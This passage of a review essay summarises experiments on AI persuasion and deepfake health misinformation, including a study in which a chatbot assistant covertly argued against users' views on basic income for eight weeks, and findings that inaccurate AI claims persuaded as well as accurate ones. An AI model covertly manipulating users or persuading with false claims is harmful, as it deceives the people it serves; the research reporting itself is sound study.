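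The most worrying finding for health misinformation is that inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants also seemed unable to tell them apart, because those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. The researchers did not assign true and false claims at random, so these findings are correlational, but they give little reason to hope that people will notice when a fluent AI is wrong.

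A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects on opinion mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. When people from the charity experiment got another bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

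This is strong evidence that AI argues persuasively, at least about policy with paid participants. It does not support the fear about synthetic media, because the AI used only text. If anything, a deepfake now has to be more persuasive to outdo text, since someone spreading a false claim in writing can use a chatbot that answers each objection. The chatbot's advantage may not carry over fully to health, since the American HPV trials found that chatbots did no better than ordinary public health material.

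The results could differ for spoken or filmed persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues say that rapport might matter more in those formats, but they also cite recent large studies of political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Participants in these experiments agreed to sit through a persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with the usual features of a commercial product and paid American voters to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

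For one group, the assistant secretly argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary assistant. At the end of the eight weeks, one of those two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

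Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07). A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, hidden persuasion would have moved the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

One reason for the gap is that many people never encountered the argument. The researchers chose basic income because it connects with everyday talk about work and money, but only a third of the group had come across it after five weeks. The share rose to 60% after the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Over the whole period, the assistant raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations.

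Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Being in the hidden persuasion group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the assistant affected only those who heard the argument, the effect on them was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07. This is about twice the original estimate, but still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

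The argument was also much weaker when it did appear. The sentences that mentioned basic income totalled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Some participants had heard the argument weeks before the final survey, while the others answered straight after their chat. People whose conversations had offered an opening within the last day moved by about 0.10, which suggests that some of the effect faded over time, although the researchers did not randomly assign who had a recent opening.

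Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. Their result supports that conclusion in the case where a company quietly alters a chatbot. It does not show that every laboratory effect would be ten times smaller in real life, because the two groups saw different messages as well as being in different settings. An overt 200-word argument might keep more of its effect outside a survey than a passing remark does.

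Supplement sellers who use fake doctors persuade openly, so they don't have to wait for a conversation to turn naturally to their subject. They do struggle to hold people's attention, as Ho and colleagues found with real doctors' videos. Health also differs from basic income as a topic because ill people look for advice. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to keep taking metformin, for example, has started a conversation in which it could persuade her.

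Participants in the experiment who got the hidden arguments were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A large AI company would lose customers that way, but an anonymous account selling a fake cure has much less to lose.

### Speaking avatars against a text chatbot

Neither study compared formats. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) did in *Whale You Go Green?*, but they studied packaging choices, not health behaviour. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to talk for at least five minutes with one of four speaking avatars, to type to a text chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, the climate activist Greta Thunberg, the actress Emma Watson and an unnamed woman. Before and after, for each of four kinds of goods, participants chose between two products at the same price,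 one with less packaging.

The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, because neither had a famous identity and both worked from the same facts and similar instructions. People who spoke with the woman chose an average of 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed to the chatbot (95% interval 0.10 to 0.67), or about one more in every ten choices. The text chatbot had no detectable effect compared with no conversation (difference 0.00, 95% interval −0.28 to 0.28).

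This experiment is evidence that format can matter, and it tested this directly rather than by comparing separate studies. But the avatar had a face, a synthetic voice and spoken conversation, and the chatbot had none of these, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. If the benefit came from speaking instead of typing, a telephone call might have worked as well.

The text chatbot may also have been less persuasive than it could have been. All the conversational agents could bring up one comparison about refills but otherwise gave figures only when asked. Hackenburg and colleagues instead told their AI to argue with as much information as possible, and its text was highly persuasive. A text chatbot that gave more information about packaging might have eliminated the difference.

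Participants chose products by clicking on pictures and did not buy anything. Those who had no conversation also chose more low-packaging products the second time, by 0.57 on average. The avatars had no detectable effect on how much participants pledged to a climate cause from their bonus, or on their willingness to share climate information. The avatar of an unnamed woman did not significantly improve attitudes to the environment compared with the text chatbot.

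About half the participants returned two months later. By then, only the beluga group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the group that had no conversation. Some people had also talked to their avatar again during those two months. The unnamed woman's advantage over no conversation was 0.26, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.76, so it may or may not have lasted.

The famous faces did not influence participants' choice of products significantly more than the unnamed woman did. This does not rule out the idea that a deepfake gets its power from the person it imitates, because the researchers had told participants that the public figures were AI simulations with no connection to the real people. Viewers of the Tam video, by contrast, may believe that she is speaking.

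Other research on talking agents is mixed. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn cite an experiment in which text, voice and avatar versions of an AI had similar effects, and another in which an embodied agent felt more present to people but did not reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks.

### The case for concern

People who worry about AI persuasion can accept most of these limits and still argue that the experiments underestimate future effects. Singh and Jagolinzer emphasise that fakes are improving. This is a sound objection to the older deepfake studies, but greater realism can add only so much, because even genuine video was only modestly more persuasive than text in the MIT experiments.

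In *Weaponising AI for political persuasion*, the security and privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik expects AI to gain influence by producing masses of claims that sound factual, without needing to understand the individual. This fits the results with debaters well, since more claims within a conversation went with more persuasion. In a feed, however, a thousand extra posts compete for the same few minutes of attention. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than making it. Olejnik's side can reply that platforms distribute a popular video for free, so a seller who posts hundreds of cheap videos needs only one to spread.

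The psychologist Tom Stafford takes a more hopeful view of the same evidence in *Language models are persuasive*. He suggests that if AI persuades best with facts and evidence, that may be a good thing. He recognises the pessimistic reply that people will invent facts when they can't find them, but doubts that facts will lose all their value. The finding that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones favours the pessimists, since a false health claim then only has to sound like evidence to persuade.

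The claim that tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive has less support than its prominence in public warnings suggests. Singh and Jagolinzer describe actors who work out people's personality types from online data and choose messages to suit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experiments found that personalised messages gained about 3 percentage points, while others found small effects or none. Sellers can also target people by choosing who sees a message, without tailoring it to personality. Facebook's algorithm seemed to find people with diabetes for the fake endorsement by Jonathan Shaw, and sellers can target written adverts in the same way.

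An interactive fake of a patient's own doctor could argue like the AI in the debating experiments, speak like the avatars and exploit trust the patient has built up over years. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were all strangers, and that messages within an existing relationship, such as between doctor and patient, can be unusually effective. Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, was one of the experts surveyed by Loth and colleagues. She warned that people are forming emotional bonds with chatbots and that someone could use these bonds against them.

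Nobody has tested such a fake with a false health claim, and the advantages of video and AI-written arguments may not add together. At an ordinary speaking pace, a doctor on screen would need about two minutes to say the 294 words that the AI wrote in a single reply. If the AI beat the debaters because it made more claims in less time, speaking the replies could remove part of that advantage. A version that also sends text might avoid the problem.

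### The sceptical case

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Felix Simon says he thinks persuasive AI is not about to swing elections: "It isn't even close." The experiment with hidden persuasion supports him, because the chatbot had eight weeks and a favourable topic and still moved opinion very little. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own results show how persuasive AI can be, add that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than its effect on each of them, so exposure can matter more than how persuasive the content is.

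Sceptics also doubt that AI adds much to what already exists. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on deception and persuasion by language models, cites Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) for the view that these models may have little impact on persuasion. Advertisers, campaigners and governments have spent decades refining their methods, and AI may improve little on them. The argument is at least as strong for vaccine misinformation. The clot story was online as text three years before the deepfake of Tam, and anyone inclined to believe it could find it.

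One reply to the sceptics is that cheap synthetic video can reach people who have difficulty reading, while text does not, however plentiful it is. The sceptics' evidence that effects on each person are small doesn't address this possible increase in the number of people reached.

Another reply is that a small average effect can still mean serious harm to a few people. Velez and colleagues accept that even an effect as small as the one they found could matter in a close election. In health, the harm doesn't depend on reaching a threshold, because every missed dose or abandoned prescription counts separately. Suppose a fake doctor reaches 500,000 people and persuades one in 5,000 of them to stop taking a drug they need. That would put 100 people in danger, but an experiment with 1,000 viewers would probably not include anyone who was persuaded to stop.

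Sceptics can accept this and still doubt that the format is to blame. David, the Australian who gave up his diabetes medicine, had only read a fake article. Rare, severe reactions to a false claim are equally hard to detect among people who read it and people who watch it, so experiments of the usual size can't show which format causes more of them.
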